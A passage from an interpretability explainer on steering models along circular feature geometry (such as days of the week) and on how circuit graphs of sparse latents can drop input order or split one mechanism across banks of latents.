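Steering along a ray is simple because a larger activation means more of the same thing. On a circle, the straight path between two values leaves the feature's normal range. Monday and Thursday are 154° apart on an evenly spaced circle, so the midpoint of the straight line between them has only 22% of the normal radius. Steering a model to that point might make the day unclear instead of shifting it to one in between. Moving along the arc avoids this. Dooms and colleagues hope that latents with explicit geometry will make such edits more reliable.

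Circuit graphs, which draw latents as nodes and their influence on each other as arrows, also lose information if they show only which latents are active. In the toy transformer, a graph that listed only the active symbol latents would omit the order of the inputs, but weighting the arrows by activation would preserve it.

Banks create the opposite problem by making one mechanism look like many. Suppose ten latents encode the character count and ten encode the line width. Comparing the two could involve 100 pairs of latents, but a single prompt activates about four of them. The graph for a prompt with a longer line would have different nodes and arrows, even though the boundary head performs the same comparison. Merging each bank into one node with a value would make the two graphs differ only in those values.
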